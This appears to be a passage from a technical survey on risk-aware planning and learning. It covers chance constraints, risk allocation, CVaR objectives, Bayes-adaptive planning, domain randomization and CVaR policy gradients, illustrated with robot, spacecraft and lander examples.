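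The best policy may also have to choose at random. With a 10% chance of a fall on the bridge and a limit of 5%, the robot from the first section had to take the road, for a return of 5. If it tosses a coin between the bridge and the road, its overall risk is exactly 5% and its average return is 6. Brázdil and colleagues note that randomized policies are strictly more powerful for these problems. Randomizing is a sensible way to use the 5% allowance for a fleet of delivery robots. It is less attractive for a passenger, who faces the full 10% risk on any trip over the bridge.

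### Sharing out the risk

The joint probability is hard to compute because a mission can fail in many places and the errors at different times are related. Ono, Williams and Blackmore avoid the computation with Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$\Pr(A_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }A_N)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(A_i).$$

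Their method, risk allocation, then has four steps:

1. List the separate ways to fail, such as hitting a particular wall at a particular time.
2. Give each one an allowance $\delta_i$, so that the allowances add up to at most $\Delta$.
3. Convert each allowance into a safety margin. If the position error towards a wall is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation $\sigma$, a 1% allowance requires a margin of $2.33\sigma$ and a 0.1% allowance requires $3.09\sigma$.
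4. Optimize the route and the allowances together, so that more of the allowance goes to the places where a narrower margin saves most.

The paper illustrates the last step with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing along a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corners.

The two crossings show that an equal split can rule out a better plan that meets the risk limit. The mission limit is 20%, and the crossings have risks of 15% and 5%. An equal split allows 10% for each, so it rejects the first crossing even though the whole plan is within the limit. A flexible split allows 15% and 5% and accepts the plan. If the falls are independent, the exact joint risk is $1-0.85\times0.95=19.25\%$, slightly below the summed bound of 20%. With the usual payoffs of 10 for a crossing,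 −20 for a fall and 5 for a road, and with someone to pull the robot out after a fall, crossing both rivers averages 14, while taking the road at the first river and crossing the second averages 13.5.

The difference was larger in the test with randomly placed obstacles. Under a 1% limit, flexible allocation gave an average failure probability of 0.96%, while an equal split gave 0.02%, leaving almost the entire allowance unused. Flexible allocation improved the planning objective by about 8% on average, but took 55 seconds to compute a plan, compared with 0.4 seconds for the equal split. A third method, which approximated the noise with 100 random samples, exceeded the limit, with an average failure probability of 12.4%. In scheduling, the MIT doctoral thesis *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans* found that reallocating risk solved an additional 10% of benchmark scenarios compared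 with an equal split.

### The p-Sulu planner

Ono, Williams and Blackmore built risk allocation into a planner called p-Sulu. The user supplies a list of goals with time windows, a limit on the probability of failure for each group of goals, and a linear model of the vehicle with Gaussian noise. The planner returns a schedule and a sequence of controls. Its guarantee that they stay within the failure limits depends on the accuracy of the model.

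p-Sulu runs three nested searches. The outermost tries different schedules. For each schedule, the second chooses which side of each obstacle to pass on. With those choices fixed, the innermost search optimizes the route and allowances together. This problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. The outer searches save time by solving easier versions of the problem first and dropping any branch whose easier version has a best solution worse than the best plan found so far. Computing time still grows exponentially with the number of obstacles.

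One test simulated an air taxi flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The flight was allowed at most a 10% chance of failing to use the right runways, a 10% chance of missing the scenic regions on the way, and a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone. Plans from Sulu, an older planner that ignores noise, had a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone across three scenarios. Plans from p-Sulu had a chance below 0.003% in all three, but their objective value, a rough measure of fuel use, was 11% to 14% higher. p-Sulu took one to seven minutes to plan, which is acceptable before take-off but not during a storm.

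However, the limit applies only at the planned time steps, which were a minute apart. At the assumed top speed of 250 metres per second, the taxi can fly 15 kilometres in that time. The paper mentions a known way to tighten the constraints to cover the path between steps.

A second test simulated a Japanese cargo spacecraft approaching the International Space Station. The spacecraft had to stay inside a cone where its laser navigation works and reach a series of holding points, with a 0.5% failure limit on each requirement. p-Sulu's plan had failure probabilities of 0.24% and 0.29%, and used 0.3% more fuel than Sulu's plan, which was almost certain to fail. p-Sulu's plan used about 12 kilograms less fuel than a conventional approach along a fixed path, but the conventional approach had failure probabilities below one in a million. Chance-constrained planning doesn't count safety beyond the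 limit as a benefit, so it will trade that safety for fuel savings even when the operator might prefer to keep it.

### Finding a price from a limit

The p-Sulu planner fixes its main controls in advance and adds only a simple correction for drift. A full policy, which can choose a new action in every state, calls for dynamic programming, but a joint chance constraint doesn't fit the Bellman recursion. The recursion adds up quantities from separate steps, so it would count a run that enters two failure states twice, whereas the constraint counts it once.

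Ono, Pavone and colleagues therefore limit the expected *number* of steps spent in failure states. This number can be added up step by step, and it is never smaller than the probability of failure, so a policy that keeps it below $\Delta$ also satisfies the original limit. The algorithm then puts a price $\lambda$ on each failing step and solves

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_k g_k+\lambda\sum_k I_k\Big]-\lambda\Delta,$$

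where $g_k$ is the ordinary cost at step $k$ and $I_k$ is 1 if that step is in a failure state and 0 otherwise. For a given $\lambda$, this is a standard problem for dynamic programming. If the resulting policy is too risky, the algorithm raises the price, and if there is allowance to spare, it lowers it.

The main test simulated a Mars landing on real terrain, a square two kilometres wide with four million possible positions. The lander could correct its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, with some error after each correction. The objective was to minimise the distance a rover would then have to drive to visit its science targets.

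| Failure limit | Computed bound on failure probability | Expected drive | Price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | 911 m |

A 1% limit implies that a lander is worth only 725 metres of driving, which is absurd. At that rate, the planner would accept another percentage point of risk to save about 7 metres of driving. Cutting the limit by a factor of 100 adds less than 8 metres to the expected drive, and presumably any operator who saw these figures would choose the tighter limit. A failure probability may be easier to state than how many metres of driving a lander is worth, but an operator should still compare several limits before choosing one.

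At the 0.1% limit, the policy's risk of failure is only a sixth of what is allowed. This is because the best landing site jumps from one science target to another as the penalty on risk rises, and no penalty gives a risk close to 0.1%. A policy that chose between the two sites at random could use the full 0.1%. On average, the algorithm needed about 16 rounds and three minutes for landings with randomly placed targets. In a lunar landing with a 10% limit, allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 made a steeper, more accurate descent possible and cut the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres. All of these results come from simulations.

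Dynamic programming must compute a value for every state, which becomes impractical for larger problems. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) instead used Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It solved a chance-constrained MDP with about $3.5\times10^{13}$ states in three minutes.

### Failures with a common cause

The summed bound can leave much of the risk allowance unused when failures tend to occur together. If all $N$ failures happen in exactly the same runs, the true risk is only $\Delta/N$, so a mission with 50 such failures and a 1% limit would have a true risk of 0.02%. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, object that planners which add up risks ignore these dependencies and become much too conservative. They argue that the danger at a given place also depends on how the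 robot got there. For example, an earlier turn can cause a tethered robot to get tangled later.

The defenders reply that most path-planning problems are far from the extreme case. A vehicle can't hit two separate obstacles at once, and the summed bound is exact when failures exclude each other. For many small independent risks, a 1% limit gives a true risk of about 0.995%. Ono, Pavone and colleagues measured true risks of 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% on one map for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Some of that gap comes from other parts of the algorithm, and the waste seems tolerable. In the air-taxi test, though, the plan left nearly three-quarters of the no-fly allowance unused.

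The objection is more serious when the planner doesn't know some fact that affects every step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bridge has a crack. A cracked bridge fails on half of all crossings and a sound one on 5%, so the first crossing has a risk of 9.5%. The summed bound for two crossings is 19%, but the exact risk is 16.3%, because surviving the first crossing is evidence that the bridge is sound. If the limit were 18%, a planner using the summed bound would reject this plan even though its exact risk is within the limit. Still, the summed bound never understates the risk, provided that the separate probabilities are right.

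### When the robot can't see the state

The crack is a hidden state, and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model for such cases. The robot receives observations that depend on the state and maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states it could be in. A chance-constrained POMDP limits the probability of ever entering a failure state, averaged over that belief.

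Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived a recursion for this probability, which they call the execution risk. If $\rho(b)$ is the probability, under belief $b$, that the robot is in a failure state now, then

$$\mathrm{er}(b)=\rho(b)+\big(1-\rho(b)\big)\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,\text{safe})\;\mathrm{er}(b_o),$$

where $o$ is the next observation and $b_o$ the updated belief of a robot that has been safe so far. Conditioning on safety is what gives 16.3% instead of 19% for the cracked bridge.

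Santana and colleagues' search algorithm, RAO\*, explores a tree that branches on the robot's possible actions and on the observations that might follow. It scores unexplored branches with optimistic estimates of both reward and risk. If even the optimistic risk estimate is above the allowance, the algorithm discards the branch. They tested RAO\* on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions.

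Optimistic risk estimates are safe if the search finishes, but a search that stops early can accept a plan that exceeds the risk limit. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, where the limit is 2/3. The interrupted search assigns zero risk to a state it hasn't explored, so it estimates the risk of its plan at 1/4 when the true risk is 3/4. They also point out that RAO\* considers only deterministic policies, whose average return can be arbitrarily worse than that of the best randomized policy.

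Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, criticize the constraint because it averages over what the robot may learn later. Suppose a wind gauge reads "strong" on one day in five, and crossing a bridge fails half the time on those days but is safe on others. Always crossing has a 10% risk and satisfies a 10% limit, but on a windy day the robot would start a crossing that it believes has a 50% chance of failing. RAO\* partly avoids this by applying the constraint again at later beliefs in the tree. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead require that, with high probability, the robot's belief remain acceptably safe throughout the mission. This is closer to what most operators probably mean by a safe policy, though it requires two thresholds instead of one.

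### Chance, CVaR and expected-cost limits

As the bridge example showed, a chance constraint does not account for how bad a failure is. Setting a separate limit on the probability of each kind of failure partly solves this. The air taxi, for example, had a much stricter limit for entering no-fly zones than for missing the scenery. Leaving out severity matters little if every failure means losing the vehicle, as in a crash landing on Mars.

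When failures vary in severity, a CVaR constraint can replace the chance constraint. Let $L$ be the amount by which a run exceeds a safety limit, so that $L>0$ means failure. The CVaR constraint requires the average of $L$ over the worst fraction $\Delta$ of runs to be zero or less. This is stricter than the chance constraint, because if more than a fraction $\Delta$ of runs failed, every run in the worst fraction would have a positive $L$, and so would their average. For Gaussian errors and $\Delta = 1\%$, the safety margin grows from $2.33\sigma$ to $2.67\sigma$, which lowers the failure probability to about 0.4%.

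The CVaR version is also easier to optimize. CVaR is a standard convex approximation of a chance constraint, a type of approximation that Nemirovski and Shapiro studied in 2006. To see why convexity matters, suppose an operator has 10 units of charge to divide between two drones. Each flight needs 2 units, or 8 if there is a headwind, which each drone meets independently with a 10% chance. If one drone gets 8 units and the other gets 2, the plan fails only if the second meets a headwind, so the risk is 10% whichever drone gets more. An equal split fails if either drone meets a headwind, so the risk is 19%. With a 10% limit, there is a gap between the two acceptable plans, and a solver that improves a plan in small steps can't get from one to the other. When $L$ is a convex function of the plan, as the larger of the two shortfalls is here, any plan between two that satisfy a CVaR constraint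 also satisfies it. In this example, though, the CVaR constraint removes the gap by rejecting all three plans, because each is short of charge throughout its worst tenth of cases.

A limit on expected cost is a different requirement again. It is the usual constraint in the literature on constrained MDPs, and it coincides with a chance constraint only if the cost is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. For any other cost, a low average can hide frequent small losses or rare enormous ones. The three limits can disagree about the same plans:

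| Plan | Probability of damage (limit 10%) | Average damage (limit 3) | Average damage in the worst tenth of runs (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 100 in 5% of runs | 5%, passes | 5, fails | 50, fails |
| Damage of 5 in 40% of runs | 40%, fails | 2, passes | 5, passes |
| Damage of 120 in 2% of runs | 2%, passes | 2.4, passes | 24, fails |

An expected-cost limit suits a fleet owner with a repair budget, since costs average out over many runs, but it is a poor fit for a single vehicle that must not crash. The plan with frequent small damage meets the CVaR limit because that limit doesn't treat all damage as failure. The CVaR limit does guarantee that damage exceeds 10 in at most a tenth of runs.

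A chance constraint can use a threshold in the same way. Chatterjee and colleagues study policies that must achieve a minimum total return with a given probability. They show that adding the time and the reward so far to the state turns this requirement into an ordinary chance constraint, because a run that ends below the minimum then ends in a failure state. Adding information to the state also makes static CVaR solvable by dynamic programming, and it enlarges the state space in both cases.

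## Averaging over many models: domain randomization and Bayesian methods

A robust planner prepares for the worst model in its uncertainty set. Supporters of averaging object that this discards information about how likely each model is. If engineers have seen four falls in forty crossings, for example, a failure rate of 0.1 is about 18 times as likely to produce that record as a rate of 0.25. An uncertainty set can only include 0.25 or leave it out, but a probability distribution can give it a small weight.

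Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, let $\mathcal{U}$ be the uncertainty set, and let $\omega$ be a distribution over the models in it. The two planners then solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{m\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) calls the average on the right the soft-robust objective. For any policy, this average is at least as high as the worst case on the left. If $\omega$ puts all its weight on the best estimate, we get the nominal problem again.

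### A policy that learns which model it faces

The strongest argument for averaging depends on memory. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries over the same bridge, and someone pulls it out after each fall. The failure rate $p$ is either 0.05 or 0.25, with equal probability, and is the same for all ten deliveries. The table gives the expected total return of several policies.

| Policy | If $p=0.05$ | If $p=0.25$ | Average |
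|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always take the bridge | 85 | 25 | 55 |
| Take the bridge until the first fall, then the road | 78.1 | 40.6 | 59.3 |
| Best choice if $p$ were known | 85 | 50 | 67.5 |

A worst-case planner takes the road every day, because every crossing lowers the expected return if $p$ is 0.25. The policy that switches after a fall has a better average than either fixed choice, and it does much better on the bad bridge than always crossing. It still does worse there than always taking the road, because the robot has to risk falling to find out which bridge it has. That risk is acceptable if someone can rescue the robot, but not if the first fall destroys it.

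Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested this argument on a choice between two slot machines. The training data covered only the first machine, which paid out half the time. A conservative learner with a large enough penalty for unfamiliar actions played only that machine. A learner that averaged over possible payout rates tried the second machine briefly and then stayed with the better one. Experimenting this way lost a little when the second machine was worse and gained much more when it was better. On 33 harder benchmark datasets, their full method was competitive with the leading conservative ones.

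### Beliefs as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns this kind of learning into a planning problem. Its state is a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is a belief about which model is true. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each model by the probability of the observed result under that model. In the delivery example, a fall is five times as likely at $p=0.25$ as at $p=0.05$, so after a fall on the first crossing, the odds are five to one that the bridge is bad.

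Murphy gives the Bellman equation for this enlarged problem:

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

where $P(s'\mid s,b,a)$ averages the transition probability over the belief and $b'$ is the updated belief. The equation takes into account what an action will teach the planner as well as its immediate reward.

For the ten deliveries, the belief depends only on the numbers of safe crossings and falls, so the problem is small enough to solve by hand. The best policy takes the bridge until the first fall. It then goes back to the bridge if at least four crossings were safe before the fall, and otherwise takes the road. Its average return is 59.5. After four safe crossings and a fall, the next crossing has an expected return of only 4.5, less than the road's 5. The policy crosses anyway because five deliveries remain, and a few more safe crossings would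 suggest that this is the good bridge. Its average return is still well below the 67.5 for a robot that knows $p$ from the start. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out, the known-model optimum is always an upper limit.

Larger problems are much harder. With three actions and ten possible next states, there are 30 possible continuations at every step and about 590 trillion histories after ten steps, although some of them lead to the same belief. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the number of combined states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. *VariBAD* (2019) notes that computing the updated belief is often intractable, and that planning over beliefs is usually intractable even when the belief is correct. It trains one network to infer an approximate belief and another to act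 on it, so no planning is needed after training.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization takes a simpler approach. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a set of simulator parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, from a chosen distribution.
2. Run the policy for one episode in that simulator, without telling it the parameters.
3. Use the rewards to update the policy.

The updates are meant to raise the average of $J(\pi;\xi)$ over the distribution, so this is a way to optimize the soft-robust objective by sampling. If the policy has a memory, training can also teach it to infer the parameters from what has happened so far and adjust its actions. It then approximates a solution to the Bayes-adaptive problem, with the designer's distribution as the initial belief. The parameters can also be non-physical, such as how often each of a language model's software tools fails.

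Drawing the parameters once per episode matters because the policy can learn about them only if they stay fixed for a while. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) describes a typical set-up for a humanoid robot, in which the training program independently draws properties of the robot, its contacts and its sensors at the start of each episode. For example, the delay before a command takes effect is 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds.

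The designer has to choose which parameters to vary and how widely. *HuMBLE* (2026) varied link masses, joint friction and other properties of its robots. When the final policy was first tried on a Unitree G1 humanoid, the robot's ankles were too stiff, so *HuMBLE* added random terrain roughness to the simulator. Tests on the real robot can therefore reveal that the distribution leaves something out, and it is safest to run them where a failure does little damage.

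Making every range wide can make a policy too cautious. For example, a policy that must work on both slippery and sticky floors may walk cautiously on all of them. According to *FADA* (2026), domain randomization is now standard in humanoid control, but broad ranges often produce overly conservative policies. Averaging can therefore lead to the same excessive caution that its supporters criticize in worst-case planning.

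### The robot hand

Domain randomization had early successes with images and simple robots. For example, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push an object to a target, and the arm then did so in reality without further training.

At OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) followed with a much harder test in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. They varied the block's dimensions by up to 5%, masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%, and added effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays and small random forces. The table shows results from ten trials of each policy on the real hand. Each trial ended after 50 successes, a dropped block or a timeout.

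| Training | Median successes | Mean successes |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without varied physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without the added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 |
| All randomizations, policy without memory | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Individual trials with all randomizations ranged from 1 to 50 successes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between full randomization and none is large. The policy without memory was run at a different time from the others, which weakens that comparison. More direct evidence that memory helped is that, after five seconds of simulated handling, the network's internal state could be used to correctly predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. But learning the task with randomization took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years in a fixed simulator.

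The ranges also needed repeated adjustment. A year later, after changes to the hand and the simulator, the same policy achieved a median of only 2 successes. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization to replace this manual adjustment. Training begins in a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and measures the policy's performance. It widens that parameter's range if performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if below a lower one.

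On the block task, a new policy trained with the old manual ranges had a median of 1 success on the real hand. Automatic ranges raised this to 11.5 after the same training time, and to 42 in a much longer and larger run. For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves, and a policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience controlled the fingers. In 10 trials on a scramble that needed 26 face rotations, the best policy finished twice and got at least halfway 6 times. It relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of the faces. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

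The policy also appeared to learn during each trial. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again. More recently, the experiments in *EigenDEXplore* (2026) used automatic randomization to train another robot hand to turn a cube.

### What the guarantees require

These results came before a good explanation of why the method worked. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, compared the policy with the best average over $M$ simulators to the best possible policy for the real environment. Over $H$ steps, they proved that the difference in return is at most of order

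$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $D$ is a limit on the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The proof requires a policy with memory, and it assumes that one of the simulators matches reality exactly.

The theorem also requires $D$ to be finite, so the robot must be able to recover from any mistake. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. It therefore supports averaging for a robot hand that can pick up its block again, but not for a vehicle that could be destroyed while still learning about its environment.

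The bound gets worse as the number of simulators grows, partly because uniform sampling ignores any data from the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes this criticism and studies fitting the sampling distribution to recorded data before training. It examines whether the fitted distribution approaches the real dynamics as the amount of data grows, and how much fitting reduces the loss on the real system.

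Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a precise result for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their method estimates the system from $N$ experiments, draws a region around the estimate that contains the true system with high probability, and minimizes the average cost over that region. For large $N$, the excess cost is at most a constant times

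$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(HF^{-1}\big),$$

where $F$ measures how much each experiment reveals about the unknown parameters and $H$ here measures how much errors in them raise the cost. Apart from the constant, no method can do better. Their bound for a worst-case controller also falls as $1/N$, but it is larger because it treats every parameter as if it were as harmful as the worst one.

With little data, the worst-case controller has the stronger guarantee. Fujinami and colleagues illustrate why caution helps at that stage with a system that multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, when the estimate is 1.01. The controller that is optimal for the estimate reduces the multiplier by only about 0.042, so the true state still grows without limit. In their simulations, averaging also stabilized a system with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate did. They couldn't prove that it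 always would, because a controller that performs well on average over a wide region might still perform very badly near the true system.

### What an average can hide

That gap in the proof reflects the main objection to averaging. Suppose there are 100 equally likely simulators, and some policy loses at most 1 point in each of them compared with the best policy for that simulator. The policy with the best average then loses at most 1 point on average, but it could lose 100 points in one simulator and nothing in the others. If that one simulator matches reality, the good average doesn't help. Chen and colleagues' bound allows for this possibility, which is one reason it grows with $M$.

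One reply is to widen the ranges so that training includes more difficult cases. This helps if the policy fails because it never trained on such cases, but combinations of several extreme values remain rare. If a failure requires three independently drawn parameters to each fall in the worst tenth of their range, only one episode in a thousand will include it. Automatic randomization tests the edges of the ranges, but only for one parameter at a time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that wide ranges are not enough by themselves.

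The other reply is to give the bad cases more weight. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives guarantees on a chosen quantile of the expected return across models. An earlier and simpler method, EPOpt (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), draws 240 simulated models at each update, runs the policy once in each, and trains only on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the runs, which is 24 runs when $\alpha=0.1$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary domain randomization, and smaller values move the method closer to training for the worst case.

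EPOpt's stated objective is CVaR over models, not over runs. But each model gets only one run, so the algorithm can't distinguish a bad model from bad luck. The two versions gave very different answers for the bridge, but the difference probably matters less in EPOpt's tests, where most of the variation between runs came from the models.

Rajeswaran and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its mass, friction, joint damping and inertia. With a policy trained at a single mass, the hopper fell over when its mass changed even slightly. The next table shows returns over a grid of models for different settings. Training always began with 100 updates on all the runs, because using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable.

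| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs ($\alpha=1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 20% of runs | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst tenth more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. The 5th percentile improved much less, so the policy still did badly in a small share of cases. Training on the worst twentieth hardly helped those cases and lowered the mean further. Most of the improvement over the single-model policy came from training on many models, rather than from focusing on the worst cases. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the policy trained on the worst tenth also performed well across the range of models.

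EPOpt gave some protection against variation in a parameter that the designers hadn't varied in training. A hopper trained only on models with the same mass still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training varied the mass. If the initial distribution was far from the true system, EPOpt could also update the distribution using runs on that system. In a simulated test of this kind, it found a good hopping policy after 11 runs on the target system, while standard training from scratch needed more than 20,000.

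Putting extra weight on the worst simulators can't help if all the simulators share the same error. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator can be made as close to reality as desired, yet the policy that domain randomization chooses still breaks a safety limit in the real environment. This happens for every distribution over the simulators, including one that puts all its weight on the worst of them.

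## Whether risk measures and chance constraints work with deep reinforcement learning

Neural networks often learn poorly from only their worst runs, as EPOpt did at the start of training. A planner with a model can calculate how likely each disaster is, but a learning system has to estimate its worst outcomes from the few bad runs it samples. One approach adjusts the policy directly, using the worst runs in each batch. Another trains a network to predict the distribution of returns, then chooses actions based on the lower part.

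### A gradient from the worst runs

An ordinary policy gradient method runs the current policy many times and then changes the network's parameters slightly, so that actions from runs with high returns become more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent for CVaR. For each batch of $N$ runs, the algorithm does the following:

1. It sorts the runs by return and takes the return at rank $\alpha N$ from the bottom as its estimate $\hat q$ of the VaR.
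2. It discards every run with a return above $\hat q$.
3. It moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $R_i$ is the return of run $i$ and the inner sum measures how the parameters affect the probability of that run's actions. Since $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive, each update works only by making the actions of bad runs less likely. With 100 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the algorithm keeps five runs, and the fifth has a weight of zero because its return equals $\hat q$. Four runs therefore determine the whole update.

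The algorithm must subtract $\hat q$ from the returns. The ordinary policy gradient is correct on average whatever constant the algorithm subtracts, but for CVaR the constant must be the VaR, because a change in the policy also changes which runs belong to the worst fraction. If all returns were positive and the algorithm subtracted nothing, every bad run would get a positive weight, and the update would make the worst runs' actions *more* likely. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error from omitting this term can be arbitrarily large.

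Their own estimate has a small bias that shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, and they proved that repeated updates converge to a local optimum of the CVaR. They used the method to train a Tetris controller. When $\alpha$ is small, the estimate is noisy because it averages over so few runs. Importance sampling reduces the noise by drawing bad runs more often than they would naturally occur and giving each a smaller weight to compensate, and it clearly improved the Tetris results.

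### Blindness to success

The derivation assumes that returns vary continuously, but in many tasks they don't. For example, a robot may get the same score every time it fails to reach its goal before the time limit. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They say a policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the worst fraction $\beta$ of its runs all have the same return. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the runs that the algorithm keeps typically all have a return equal to $\hat q$, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

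For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its runs and gets the same low score whenever it fails. With $\alpha=0.1$ and batches of 50 runs, the algorithm keeps the worst five. If five or more runs failed, the update is zero. This happens in about 98% of batches, so the robot learns nothing from them, even though a typical batch contains about 40 successes. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They proved that the probability of avoiding it falls exponentially as the gap between $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grows.

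The objective itself is flat, so larger batches don't solve the problem. At $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is the same whether the robot fails in 90% of its runs or in 11%. Greenberg and colleagues therefore start training with $\alpha$ close to 1, where CVaR is nearly the ordinary average and improves with any reduction in failures, and gradually lower it to the target. They also use a sampler that finds high-risk conditions and selects them more often for training. The sampler needs control over the conditions of each run, which designers often have in their own simulators but rarely in the real world.

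Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, reran the method on a driving game from the 2022 paper where one car must follow another without hitting it. The sampler controlled how the leading car drove. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 80 runs per update, the method had a better average and CVaR than the plain gradient. It also learned faster than the alternative Luo and colleagues proposed.

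Lowering $\alpha$ gradually can fail because early training aims at the best average return. If the policy that achieves it is very different from the cautious one, the system may never leave it. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Return Capping* and propose a way to learn from the good runs without first training for the average.

### Learning from the good runs too

The alternative from Luo and colleagues relies on the observation that caution often matters in only a few states. A driver on an empty motorway, for instance, can drive much as a risk-neutral driver would. Their policy is a mixture,

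$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^n(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi^n$ aims for the best average, $\pi'$ is an adjustable policy and the weight $w(s)$ sets how often the system uses $\pi'$ in state $s$. The CVaR gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$ on the worst runs, while $\pi^n$ can learn from every stored run.

The first test was a 6-by-6 maze whose shortest route passed through a cell with a very noisy reward. The plain gradient was zero most of the time and never produced a reasonable policy. The mixture learned to take the longer, safe route, though here it was given a ready-made $\pi^n$. In harder tests, it had to learn $\pi^n$ as well. It steered two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant, away from a region with noisy rewards, whereas the plain gradient left both close to where they started. Ant is one of the larger tasks in this literature, with eight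 controls and a state described by 113 numbers.

In these robot tests, the agent could avoid the noise by moving in the opposite direction, which earned the same average reward. Mead and colleagues set up a lunar landing game in which the best average and the best CVaR required different landing sites, because landing on the right-hand side earned an average bonus of 70 but with a standard deviation of 100. The mixture ended up with the risk-neutral policy in this game.

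Return capping keeps every run but counts any return above a cap $C$ as exactly $C$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\min(R,C)\big].$$

Mead and colleagues proved that if $C$ equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any solution to this problem also maximizes CVaR. Since $\min(R,C)=C-(C-R)^+$, the method minimizes the average shortfall below a fixed target. The older dynamic programming approach to static CVaR does the same, and both add the reward so far to the state.

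Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves $C$ a little towards the current policy's VaR after each update. This alone could bring back blindness to success. If many runs fail with the same score, the VaR equals that score, and a cap at that level gives successful runs the same score as failed ones. The algorithm therefore also sets a minimum for $C$, for example slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

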